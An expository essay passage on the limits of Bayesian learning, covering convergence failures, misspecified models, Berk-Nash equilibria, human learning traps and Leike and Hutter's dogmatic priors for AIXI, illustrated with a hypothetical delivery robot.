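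One of Belot's problems is to decide whether a sequence of zeros and ones is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same pattern forever. If the robot logs the state of the door every day, someone who controls the lock and can read the robot's beliefs can keep it changing its mind forever. This person repeats a pattern until the robot thinks the sequence is at least 50% likely to be periodic, breaks the pattern until the probability drops below 50%, and then starts repeating again. The robot could escape this only by settling on one answer for good, but any finite record has both periodic and non-periodic continuations, so it would then be wrong about some of them. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences. Belot accepts that every other method does too, but he objects that only Bayesians have to be certain that it won't happen to them.

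How worrying this is depends on what "typical" means. Belot uses a topological definition, based on how sequences are arranged in the space of all sequences, not on how probable they are. For example, a fair coin is certain to land heads half the time in the long run, yet the sequences in which it does so are negligible under the topological definition. So failure can be typical in Belot's sense without being likely. *Pride and Probability* (2024) narrows the objection further by identifying several classes of problems for which convergence is typical even under the topological definition. But it also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which convergence isn't typical.

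Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that the worry mostly goes away if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. This seems right as far as it goes, because an agent that expects to succeed in the limit can still give a sizeable probability to being wrong after a thousand observations, or a million. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, would instead drop the rule of countable additivity, by which the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, an agent can doubt that it will succeed in the long run. But dropping it may have a serious drawback. Ruobin Gong and colleagues argue in the journal *Ergo* that the "modest" beliefs this permits include deceptive ones, which converge to certainty in something false, and they don't think this counts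 as modesty.

The $\ln(1/w)$ bound averages over data from the true process and holds for every process with positive prior weight, so it reflects more than the agent's confidence in its own beliefs. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. The agent itself cannot tell whether the sequence it faces has positive weight.

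### Priors that cover everything and still mislead

In 1963 the statistician David Freedman proved that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, an observer will converge on the true chances as long as the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small. This condition is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Belot reports Freedman's result that for any true hypothesis and any false one, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and yet leads the observer to become certain of the false one.

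For example, the robot might try to learn how many parcels will be waiting each morning, when the number has no upper limit. It puts half of its prior on a hypothesis that allows any number of parcels but has the wrong frequencies. It spreads the other half over hypotheses that have the right relative frequencies up to some maximum, such as 10, 11 or 12, and rule out anything larger. Those with high maximums are extremely close to the truth, but each is eventually refuted by a morning with more parcels than its maximum. If their weights fall steeply enough as the maximum rises, the surviving ones always have too little weight to overtake the wrong hypothesis, and the robot becomes certain of the wrong frequencies. The error bound doesn't help, because the exact truth has a weight of zero.

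Reliable priors for such problems do exist. According to Belot, statisticians' rule of thumb is that covering every hypothesis is enough to make a prior reliable when a finite number of parameters describes the hypotheses, but not when it takes infinitely many. A machine with finite memory can avoid Freedman's trap by keeping a finite list of hypotheses, though the true hypothesis may not be on it.

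### What the limit leaves open in a short life

Even when convergence is certain, it may come too late. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) turns the bound on total error into a limit on how often large errors occur. If the total is at most $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error exceeds $\varepsilon$ no more than $c/(\varepsilon\delta)$ times. Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000 and an error counts as large if it exceeds 0.01, which is about the error from giving a fair coin a 57% chance of heads. With 95% confidence, the observer will make no more than about 13,800 large errors. The robot makes only 300 predictions, so this limit does not rule out a large error in every one.

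The bound on the total is more useful to this robot. Spread over 300 predictions, 6.9 is an average error of 0.023 each, about the same as the error from giving a fair coin a 61% chance of heads. But the whole error can also come from one prediction. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 999 in 1,000 to "the door is always unlocked" and 1 in 1,000 to "the door is unlocked for 1,000 days and locked from then on", and the second is true. For 1,000 days both hypotheses predict the same thing, so the robot makes no errors and its beliefs don't change. On day 1,001 it finds the door locked, an event it still gave a probability of 1 in 1,000, and its error that day is 6.9, the entire amount the bound allows. If its designer had given the second hypothesis a prior of 1 in 10, the error would have been 2.3.

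## What an agent learns when the truth is outside its model

The $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ limit on a Bayesian observer's total error is infinite when the true process is missing from the hypothesis space. The robot whose map shows a solid wall where there is a door has this problem. A designer could correct the map, but the robot's model would still be wrong about other things, because no agent can have a complete model of the world it lives in.

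### Why the truth is usually missing

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it. A Bayesian learner needs a set of possible worlds to choose among, but Emmy can't store even one that is accurate in every detail.

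The delivery robot is in Emmy's situation. A complete model of the building would have to cover everything in it, including the robot's own memory, where the model is stored.

A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes, but it is only useful as a hypothesis if the agent can get predictions out of it. Perhaps the laws of physics fit in a small file, and Solomonoff's prior relies on short descriptions of this kind. Even so, a robot that simulated the building atom by atom would need vastly more computing power than it has.

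Even an agent with unlimited computing power can face an environment outside its model. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AIXI that meets another AIXI therefore faces an environment outside its hypothesis space, so theorems that assume the true environment is inside that space no longer apply. Game theorists ran into much the same difficulty with players who must predict one another.

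The argument is about complete models, but many questions are narrower. A robot that only needs to estimate how often one door is unlocked may well have the true frequency among its hypotheses. It will probably still make a false assumption, such as that each day is independent of the last, when the caretaker keeps the door locked for whole weeks in August.

### Berk's theorem and a fair coin

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to a Bayesian observer's beliefs when every hypothesis is false. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source and the observer has a finite list of hypotheses, then with probability 1 its beliefs concentrate on whichever hypotheses with nonzero prior probability have the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

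*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives a short derivation. Each observation multiplies the odds between hypotheses $A$ and $B$ by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over a long run, the average logarithm of that ratio approaches the difference between their divergences from the true process $\mu$. After $t$ observations, then,

$$\frac{P(A \mid x_{1:t})}{P(B \mid x_{1:t})} \approx \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\; e^{\,t\,[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,B)\,-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,A)]}$$

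If $A$ is true, the odds grow in its favour. If neither model is true, the odds still grow exponentially in favour of the one closer to the truth.

An observer watches flips of a fair coin but believes the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, and initially considers the two equally likely. The fair coin's divergence is 0.020 from 0.6 and 0.087 from 0.3. The table shows the odds after runs in which exactly half the flips are heads. The last column compares the fair coin, which the observer never considers, with 0.6, the hypothesis the observer comes to prefer.

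| Flips | Odds for 0.6 over 0.3 | How many times better a fair coin explains the flips than 0.6 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{29}$ to 1 | about 730 million |

After 100 flips, the observer is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. After 1,000 it is far surer, although the same flips are now overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis it favours. Both columns grow because the observer's confidence only compares the hypotheses in its model with each other and doesn't measure how well the best of them fits. If someone offers the observer a bet that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar on heads, it will take the bet every time because it expects to gain 5 cents on average, but it will lose an average of 5 cents per bet.

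The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence can differ from the one closest by ordinary distance. Suppose a door is unlocked on 90% of days, and an observer is choosing between the hypotheses that it is unlocked on 99% of days and on 75%. The 99% hypothesis is numerically closer, but the observer will settle on 75%, because each locked door counts heavily against a hypothesis that gave it a 1% chance, a tenth of the true frequency.

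Two hypotheses may also be equally far from the truth, as when the coin is fair and the model allows only 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on the excess of heads over tails, which wanders further and further in both directions. After 10,000 flips an excess of 100 is ordinary, and it gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 for 0.6. The observer will never stop switching between being practically certain of 0.6 and practically certain of 0.4.

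### Slowing the updates down

When the list of hypotheses is infinite, learning can go worse than Berk's theorem suggests. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen describe an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), using linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. The standard regression model assumes that data scatter equally widely around the line everywhere, but in their data the scatter varied. As the sample grew, the observer's beliefs moved to models with more and more terms rather than closer to the best available line. The usual theorems about misspecified Bayesian learning don't rule this out, because their conditions fail for this model.

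A blend of wrong hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. For example, equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6 as a coin's probability of heads give a prediction of 0.5, which is exactly right for a fair coin. A complicated regression model is a blend of many curves, and Bayes' rule weights the model by how well the blend predicts. The model can therefore gain weight even when every curve in it is poor.

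Their repair is to make each observation count for less. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, which they call the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\, P(h)$$

This is Bayes' rule when $\eta = 1$, and the observer learns nothing when $\eta = 0$. Their method, SafeBayes, estimates a suitable $\eta$ from the data and tends to choose a small one when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They call its results on their own data "quite encouraging", which seems fair given that the evidence comes from a few regression problems.

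In the coin example, slower updating delays overconfidence but doesn't prevent it. At $\eta = 0.1$, the observer who allows only 0.3 and 0.6 gives odds of about 2 to 1 for 0.6 after 100 flips, which is much more sensible than 794 to 1. But after 1,000 flips the odds reach 794 to 1 anyway, and they keep moving toward certainty because the observer still can't consider a fair coin. Slower updating also delays learning when the model is right. The robot that needed about 38 lamp reports to bring a 1-in-1,000 hypothesis up to even odds would need about 380 at this rate, so a designer can't simply set $\eta$ low to be safe.

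### When the agent's choices shape its data

The observer's bets don't affect the flips, but a robot that chooses its route also chooses which corridors it gets data about. If its model is wrong, the hypothesis that fits best can depend on the route it takes, so the robot's beliefs and behaviour affect each other.

The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this can come to rest. Let $\sigma(x)$ be how often the agent takes action $x$, let $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ be the true probabilities of what follows, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities according to hypothesis $\theta$. The misfit of a hypothesis is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions the agent takes:

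$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_{x} \sigma(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A pattern of behaviour $\sigma$ passes the test for whether it can last if an agent who believed only the hypotheses with the smallest misfit for $\sigma$ would choose to behave according to $\sigma$. Such a pattern is called a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An action that the agent never takes has zero weight in the misfit sum, so a hypothesis can be arbitrarily wrong about that action without increasing its misfit.

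In their main example, a monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 or 20, and it should always charge 2. It believes that sales equal $a - b \times \text{price}$ plus noise, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true average sales fit $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, which are just outside those ranges.

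Suppose the monopolist always charges 10. It sells 2 on average, and several lines in its model fit that, such as $37 - 3.5 \times \text{price}$. This line predicts sales of 30 at a price of 2, for a revenue of 60, so the monopolist will cut its price. Suppose instead that it always charges 2. The best fit is now $40 - 3 \times \text{price}$, which correctly predicts sales at that price but also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100. The monopolist therefore raises its price to 10, where it sells only 2 on average.

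The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other one. The best fit to the resulting data is $a = 40$ and $b = 3\tfrac{1}{3}$:

| | Price 2 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed average sales | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Actual average sales | 34 | 2 |
| Believed revenue | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Actual revenue | 68 | 20 |

The monopolist thinks the two prices are equally good, so it is willing to use both. Its average revenue over all periods is also 66.7, exactly what it expects, so checking only that average would not reveal its mistake. The mistake costs it about 2% of the revenue it could have earned.

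Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem of this kind has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that, assuming small random variations in the payoffs, if behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria. They don't prove that behaviour will settle down.

### Wrong models that do no harm, and some that do

A false model may still be right about the one thing a decision depends on. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a worker who doesn't understand that tax rates rise with income. Suppose the tax on an income of $z$ thousand dollars is $z^2/200$ thousand. Someone who averages 60 thousand pays about 30% of it in tax, but would pay 60 cents in tax on each further dollar. A worker who assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, plus noise, will learn that the share is 30% and will work too much. Another worker fits a straight line that need not pass through zero.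 This model is also false, but the slope of the line is 60%, so the second worker makes the best choice.

*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) describes a similar case. An agent studies a quantity that partly carries over from one period to the next, and wrongly assumes that the random shocks to it follow a bell curve. The agent still learns the correct rate of carry-over. It would presumably do worse if it had to prepare for extreme shocks, because how often they occur depends on the distribution it has wrong.

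At other times experience creates the false belief. Esponda and Pouzo adapt a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. In their version, each performance is pure chance and the instructor has no influence on it, but the instructor overlooks that an unusual performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the instructor criticizes everything below average and praises the rest, the next performance will on average be 0.8 standard deviations better after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it, and starts to criticize some of the good performances too. More varied feedback wouldn't correct this belief, because the instructor already has plenty of data on both praise and criticism.

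Esponda and Pouzo also apply the idea to decisions whose effects carry over from one period to the next. Their companion paper, *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2016), considers a worker who is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are scarce but doesn't realize this. She becomes too pessimistic about her chances of finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

### The overconfident manager

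Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack published a model in 2018 in which an agent's attempts to learn make its choices steadily worse. The agent overestimates its own ability, and when results disappoint, it blames something else, such as a teammate. Ba (2021) studies a variation of this model in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*.

An invented example shows how this reinforces itself. A manager's output is $a + \varphi d - d^2/2$, where $a$ is her own ability, $\varphi$ is her team's ability, and $d$ is how much work she delegates. The team's ability is 10, so she should delegate 10. She starts there, but she overestimates her own ability by 21 points.

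Output comes in 21 points lower than she expected. She is certain about herself, so she concludes that the team's ability is only $10 - 21/10 = 7.9$, and delegates 7.9 next time. Output disappoints her again, because her explanation was wrong and because she is now delegating too little. Her estimate of the team falls to $10 - 21/7.9$, or about 7.3, then to about 7.1, and eventually approaches 7. (If she pooled all her past data, she would get there more slowly.) By then output is 4.5 points lower than if she had learned nothing about her team and kept delegating 10.

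If she underestimated herself by 21 points, her first estimate would be 12.1 and her next 11.7, and she would settle at about 11.8. Her response to each mistake about the team partly undoes it, so the loss is only 1.6 points, whereas equally large overconfidence reinforces the mistake.

### Beliefs and behaviour that never settle

In 1991 Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist, much like the one above, whose price never settles. It keeps switching between two prices because its sales at each lead it to believe that the other is better.

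*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) includes a simpler case that we can adapt to the delivery robot. The robot takes either the east or the west corridor each morning, and exactly one of the two is crowded. Because people like to watch the robot, the crowded corridor is the one it has taken three times out of four. The robot assumes that its choice has no effect on which corridor is crowded, and estimates only how often the crowd is in the east one.

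While the robot takes the east corridor, its estimate rises towards 75%, until it switches to the west. There the estimate falls towards 25%, until the robot switches back. The robot never stops switching, but Esponda and colleagues prove that the proportion of days spent in each corridor converges to one half, and the estimate converges to 50%. The robot then expects a clear corridor on half of all days but gets one on only a quarter. It couldn't do any better, since both corridors are equally bad, but a planner that relied on its forecasts would schedule too many deliveries.

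With three actions, even the proportion of time spent on each may never settle. In another of their examples, an agent again believes that its actions have no effect on what it observes. Taking the first action for long enough makes the second look best, taking the second makes the third look best, and taking the third makes the first look best again. There is an equilibrium in which the agent takes each action a third of the time, but any deviation from it grows. The proportions cycle forever, and each cycle takes longer than the last because a longer record takes longer to shift.

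### When a wrong model loses to a rival

All these agents keep the same model whatever happens, though people often change theirs. Ba's agent uses one model at a time but has a second it can switch to. It compares how probable each model made the data so far, and switches if the other model does better by more than a fixed threshold. Ba then studies which wrong models the agent can keep using despite this test.

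When the monopolist charges 10, it expects to sell 6.7 but sells about 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the example, a single period at that price typically favours the true line over the monopolist's model by odds of around 50,000 to 1. The monopolist therefore has enough evidence to reject its model, but it has no rival model to compare it with.

A rival model can displace a wrong one even if the rival is also wrong. Ba proves that if some model can displace a wrong model for certain, then one that differs only slightly from the wrong model can too, because even a small step towards the truth improves the fit. But the new model may have to come from outside the original family of models. If the monopolist considers only other lines with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5, none fits its data better than its current line. Someone who tries many variations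 on a wrong idea can therefore mistakenly think they have tested it thoroughly.

Adding rival models without limit doesn't help either, because one will eventually fit the noise by luck. Ba finds that even a true model may then fail to last. A higher threshold for switching models protects it if the number of rivals is limited.

Competition may also select models by results instead of fit. Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani, whose 2020 work Ba summarizes, imagine a large population that shares a model until a few members start to consider more possibilities. Models that lead to better results then spread. A monopolist who knew the true demand would earn 68 a period instead of 66.7, so that knowledge would spread. The robot's mistake about crowds could last forever under this kind of selection, because a robot that understood crowds would not find clearer corridors. If the models were compared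 by fit, the evidence would favor the true one by 1,000 to 1 in about 53 days. A designer who judges models only by the robot's performance will miss errors like this one, which may start to matter when the robot's task changes.

Ghosh shows that an agent acting alone never does better in the long run by learning with a wrong model than with a correct one, and puts an upper limit on how much worse it can do. But in games, a false belief can change how opponents behave, and Ba cites work by Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober in which some wrong models are an advantage for this reason.

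Some wrong models can survive any rival, including the true model. Ba proves that this is possible exactly when the model has an equilibrium in which its predictions about the results of the agent's actions are perfectly accurate, and the agent has some chance of reaching that equilibrium and staying there. The agent must also start with beliefs close to those of the equilibrium. If its initial beliefs are more spread out, at least one rival will displace the model.

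Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely to survive than underconfidence because the two lead to different feedback. An underconfident manager who can delegate only certain fixed amounts may end up switching between two of them, and no single figure for her team's ability will explain her output at both. The overconfident manager settles on one amount, where a single wrong figure explains her output perfectly. When she delegates 7, she expects output 45.5 points above her true ability, and that is what she gets. A rival model with the correct figures predicts the same output, so her results can never favor it over her own. The two models' predictions differ by 9 points if she delegates 10, but as long as she believes her team's ability is 7, she has no reason to try it.

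## When beliefs stop an agent from gathering the evidence against them

The overconfident manager gets stuck partly because her model rules out the truth about her own ability. But an agent whose model contains the truth can get stuck in much the same way. The delivery robot's belief, for example, keeps it from pushing the unlocked door, the one action that would refute the belief. Psychologists call this a learning trap.

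### Two options and a pessimistic prior

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B. A always gives half a point. B gives one point 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.8 points per choice, but the agent doesn't know how often B gives the point.

The agent's starting belief about B's chance of success is a Beta(1, 3) distribution. A Beta($a$, $b$) belief gives an estimate of $a/(a+b)$, so the agent starts at 1/4. Each success adds one to $a$ and each failure adds one to $b$. The agent doesn't rule out the true chance of 0.8, so it would learn it if it kept trying B. The table shows what happens if its first tries all succeed.

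| Successes in a row | Agent's estimate for B | Chance of this, according to the agent | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | | |
| 1 | 0.40 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 5% | 51% |

Two successes make the agent indifferent, and a third makes it prefer B. The agent thinks the chance of three successes in a row is 1 in 20, but the true chance is about 51%.

A short-sighted agent, which considers only the next reward, always takes A. It gets 0.3 fewer points per choice than it could, or 300 fewer over a thousand choices. Nothing it sees will make it suspect this, because A gives exactly the reward it expects.

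A patient agent also considers how the information could improve its later choices. The first try of B loses it a quarter of a point on average. It believes there is a 1 in 8 chance that B is better than A, by an average of 0.125 points if so. Even if a single try revealed everything about B, the agent would therefore expect to gain only 1/64 of a point on each later choice. If it has 17 choices or fewer in total, it should never try B.

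With more than 80 choices, even a crude plan is worthwhile. The agent tries B, goes back to A for good if any of the first three tries fails, and otherwise stays with B. It expects to lose 0.275 points on these tries and gain 1/280 of a point on each choice after the third.

An agent that follows this plan still ends up with the worse option 49% of the time. A more patient agent would tolerate more failures, but only up to a limit. A similar calculation shows that if it has 1,000 choices left after five straight failures, another try can't be worthwhile. If the true success rate is 80%, the first five tries all fail in one case out of 3,125, and the agent then takes A for all its remaining choices.

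The economist Michael Rothschild proved a general result of this kind in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. Rothschild's shop can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes its expected profits, giving later profits less weight. Even so, it has some chance of settling on the less profitable price forever, and two identical shops can settle on different prices. Neither shop has reasoned badly, because given what it believes, more experiments would cost more than they are worth.

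### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot-stove effect after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, where they argue that any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

A simple hypothetical example shows how large the bias can be. A learner keeps trying an option until its losses outnumber its gains, then quits for good. Each try has a 60% chance of gaining a point and a 40% chance of losing one, so the option is worth 0.2 points a try on average. Even so, 40% of learners quit after their first try, and two thirds eventually quit, wrongly believing the option is bad. If the chances were reversed, all learners would eventually quit, correctly believing it is bad.

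Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains why learners correct overestimates more than underestimates. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, but a learner that underrates an option stops choosing it and gets no more evidence about it. Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose a low-rated option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Their low estimates rest on fewer observations, so these learners also correct underestimates less.

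Denrell and March conclude that people and organizations can look averse to risk and novelty simply because of how they learn. Their argument is theoretical. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports that experimenters have found the effect surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory when there is only one uncertain option. One reason may be that people are less short-sighted than in the simplest models. In Rich and Gureckis's experiment, people who could learn about an option only by trying it tried more options at the start than people who got the information without having to try it.

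Early impressions can also last when the neglected option is just as good as the favourite. In the three experiments in *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation*, the first evidence people saw made one option look more rewarding, and they then chose freely. Their preference lasted when most outcomes were good but not when most were bad. Someone whose favourite keeps giving good outcomes has little reason to check the alternative.

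### Beekeepers who avoid too many hives

Learning traps are easier to produce when people have to work out which features of an option matter. Rich and Gureckis asked 101 people to play the role of a beekeeper. On each of 64 trials, they saw a cartoon bee and decided whether to harvest honey from its hive. Harvesting earned them 2 cents if the bee was friendly and cost them 10 cents if it was dangerous. The bees varied in four features, such as spots and antennae. Only two of the features mattered, and a bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of those two, for example both spots and antennae.

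A player who decides that all spotted bees are dangerous will avoid them and never get stung again. But half of the spotted bees are friendly, so this player gives up a third of the available honey without knowing it. Trying spotted bees at random loses 4 cents a try on average, so it won't look attractive. To collect the missing honey without that loss, the player has to notice that antennae also help distinguish friendly bees from dangerous ones.

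Half of the players learned what was in a hive only if they harvested from it. The other half also learned what was in the hives they avoided. In a later test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, so carelessness alone does not explain their lower score. On average, the first group estimated that 36% of the hives were dangerous and the second estimated 28%, while the true figure was 25%.

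Rich and Gureckis also ran the task on a computer model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap if it learned to pay attention to some features over others and got feedback only on its own harvests. It avoided the trap if it got the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. So the model fell into the trap because its own choices decided which data it got, not because it had too little data.

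The same two psychologists extended this work in *The limits of learning* (2018). Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) report in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* that only about 20% of the people in those experiments learned the two-feature rule, while about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. In 2023, Ostrowski and colleagues repeated the first experiment and again found that people with partial feedback followed one-feature rules more closely, by 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.60 in the original. A separate replication by de Leeuw and colleagues in 2021 also succeeded.

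More practice doesn't help much. In the second experiment by Budiono and colleagues, 19 trapped players got a second round of learning on their own, and none of them found the best rule. The 2018 study tried several remedies, such as giving each bee distinctive features or making outcomes partly random. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that these remedies either left the trap as common as before or made people learn worse in general.

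Watching someone else works better, even without seeing what that person earns. In the first of two experiments by Hayes and colleagues, 32% of 174 players were trapped after the first phase. Some of the trapped players then watched 32 choices by a player who used the best rule, and nearly 40% of this group found it. Of those who instead watched someone who used the same mistaken rule as they did, 93% kept it. In the second experiment, the demonstrator used a different mistaken rule, harvesting from some of the hives that the trapped player avoided and avoiding some that the player knew to be safe. About 30% of the trapped players who watched this demonstrator found the best rule, even though nobody had shown it to them.

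Budiono and colleagues got weaker results with a similar design. A third of their trapped players escaped after seeing a partner use the best rule, but under 10% did after seeing one use a different mistaken rule. When the experimenters also told players their partner's rule in words, escape rates rose to 80% and just over 30%, respectively. But more than 15% of those who read a different mistaken rule adopted it, moving into another trap. All these percentages are rough because they come from groups of about 25 to 30 people.

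Such demonstrations give a trapped player a reason to try something new, though they add no direct evidence about payoffs. In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, trapped players who had seen the best rule demonstrated later harvested from 64% of hives, compared with 50% for those who had seen their own rule demonstrated.

### A prior that threatens punishment

People fall into these traps partly because their attention is limited. Hutter's idealized agent AIXI has no such limit, and it gives every computable environment a positive probability. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can still trap it.

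Their construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always take the long way round". Let $\xi$ be a standard prior over all computable environments, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ starts paying zero reward and never stops. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, mixes the two:

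$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it is no less universal than $\xi$.

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights at 1 to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent starts out 99% sure that disobedience means zero reward forever, and it is still 99% sure after a million days of obedience.

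Rewards run from 0 to 1, so disobeying has a value of 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expected value of disobeying is at most 0.0099. The agent will therefore obey $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly. If the policy $\pi$ gets only every third digit right, a dogmatic AIXI will earn a third of a point per digit, while guessing by coin toss would earn half a point. The agent will still learn to forecast its own earnings accurately, because AIXI's estimates of the value of its own policy converge to the truth, and only its beliefs about what it never does will stay wrong.

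The invariance theorem for Solomonoff's prior still limits the harm to an agent that only predicts. The dogmatic prior gives any observations at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the probability that $\xi$ gives them, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a predictor using it would lose at most 7.6 bits more over its lifetime than one using $\xi$. But an agent that acts on the same prior can lose nearly all the reward it could have had, because it can find out what happens when it disobeys only by disobeying, while a predictor sees the next digit whatever it believes. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

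This also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure's prior can also be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

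### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

Nobody would deliberately build an agent with this prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind it are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010 by comparing how easily universal computers can simulate each other. His method needed a stable distribution over all such computers, and none exists.

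Another idea is to accept only languages with short translators to and from some reference language. This leaves open which reference language to use. It also may not exclude the dogmatic prior, because the translators can be short if $\pi$ is simple and $\varepsilon$ is not too small.

The objection has some force against the extreme case, since a random language is unlikely to contain a threat aimed at a particular policy. But ordinary design choices can produce milder cases. A designer who wants the robot to leave a fire door alone might build in a strong belief that opening it is disastrous. If that belief is false, the robot won't find out. The theorem also removes one defence of universal priors, which is that an agent that rules nothing out can learn the rest from experience.

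Leike and Hutter name one exception, in which the agent can always see the full state of its world and can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time goes on, the plan that is best by its own prior ends up as good as the best possible plan.

### Ways to make an agent explore

The agent with the Beta(1, 3) belief can illustrate three common remedies.

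An optimistic agent values each option at the high end of what it considers plausible. For B, it might use the value it is 95% sure B doesn't exceed. This starts at 0.63, above A's 0.5, so the agent tries B. After one failure the figure is 0.53 and the agent tries again, but after two it is 0.45 and the agent gives up. To avoid giving up for good, it can raise the 95% over time. Optimism takes advantage of Denrell's asymmetry because it replaces underestimates with overestimates, which experience corrects.

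In Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent instead draws a value for B at random from its current belief before each choice and acts as if that value were true. At first it has a 1 in 8 chance of trying B. A success raises this chance to 5 in 16, and a failure lowers it to 1 in 16. Because the chance never reaches zero, the agent keeps returning to B and eventually learns how good it is. Denrell and March found a cruder version of this benefit in slow, imprecise or forgetful learners, who are more willing to take up risky and new options but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

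Designers can also reward the agent for information itself. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds exploration to a Bayesian agent like AIXI. Whatever universal prior the agent starts with, the average gap between its expected reward and the best available shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter point out that this guarantee is weaker than it looks. The agent can satisfy it by getting permanently stuck where rewards are terrible, because even the best policy does badly from there.

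### When one mistake is permanent

All three methods assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot makes a random move once in every hundred steps, and near a stairwell one of its ten possible moves takes it over the edge. At each step there, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling. The robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 such steps and a less than 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

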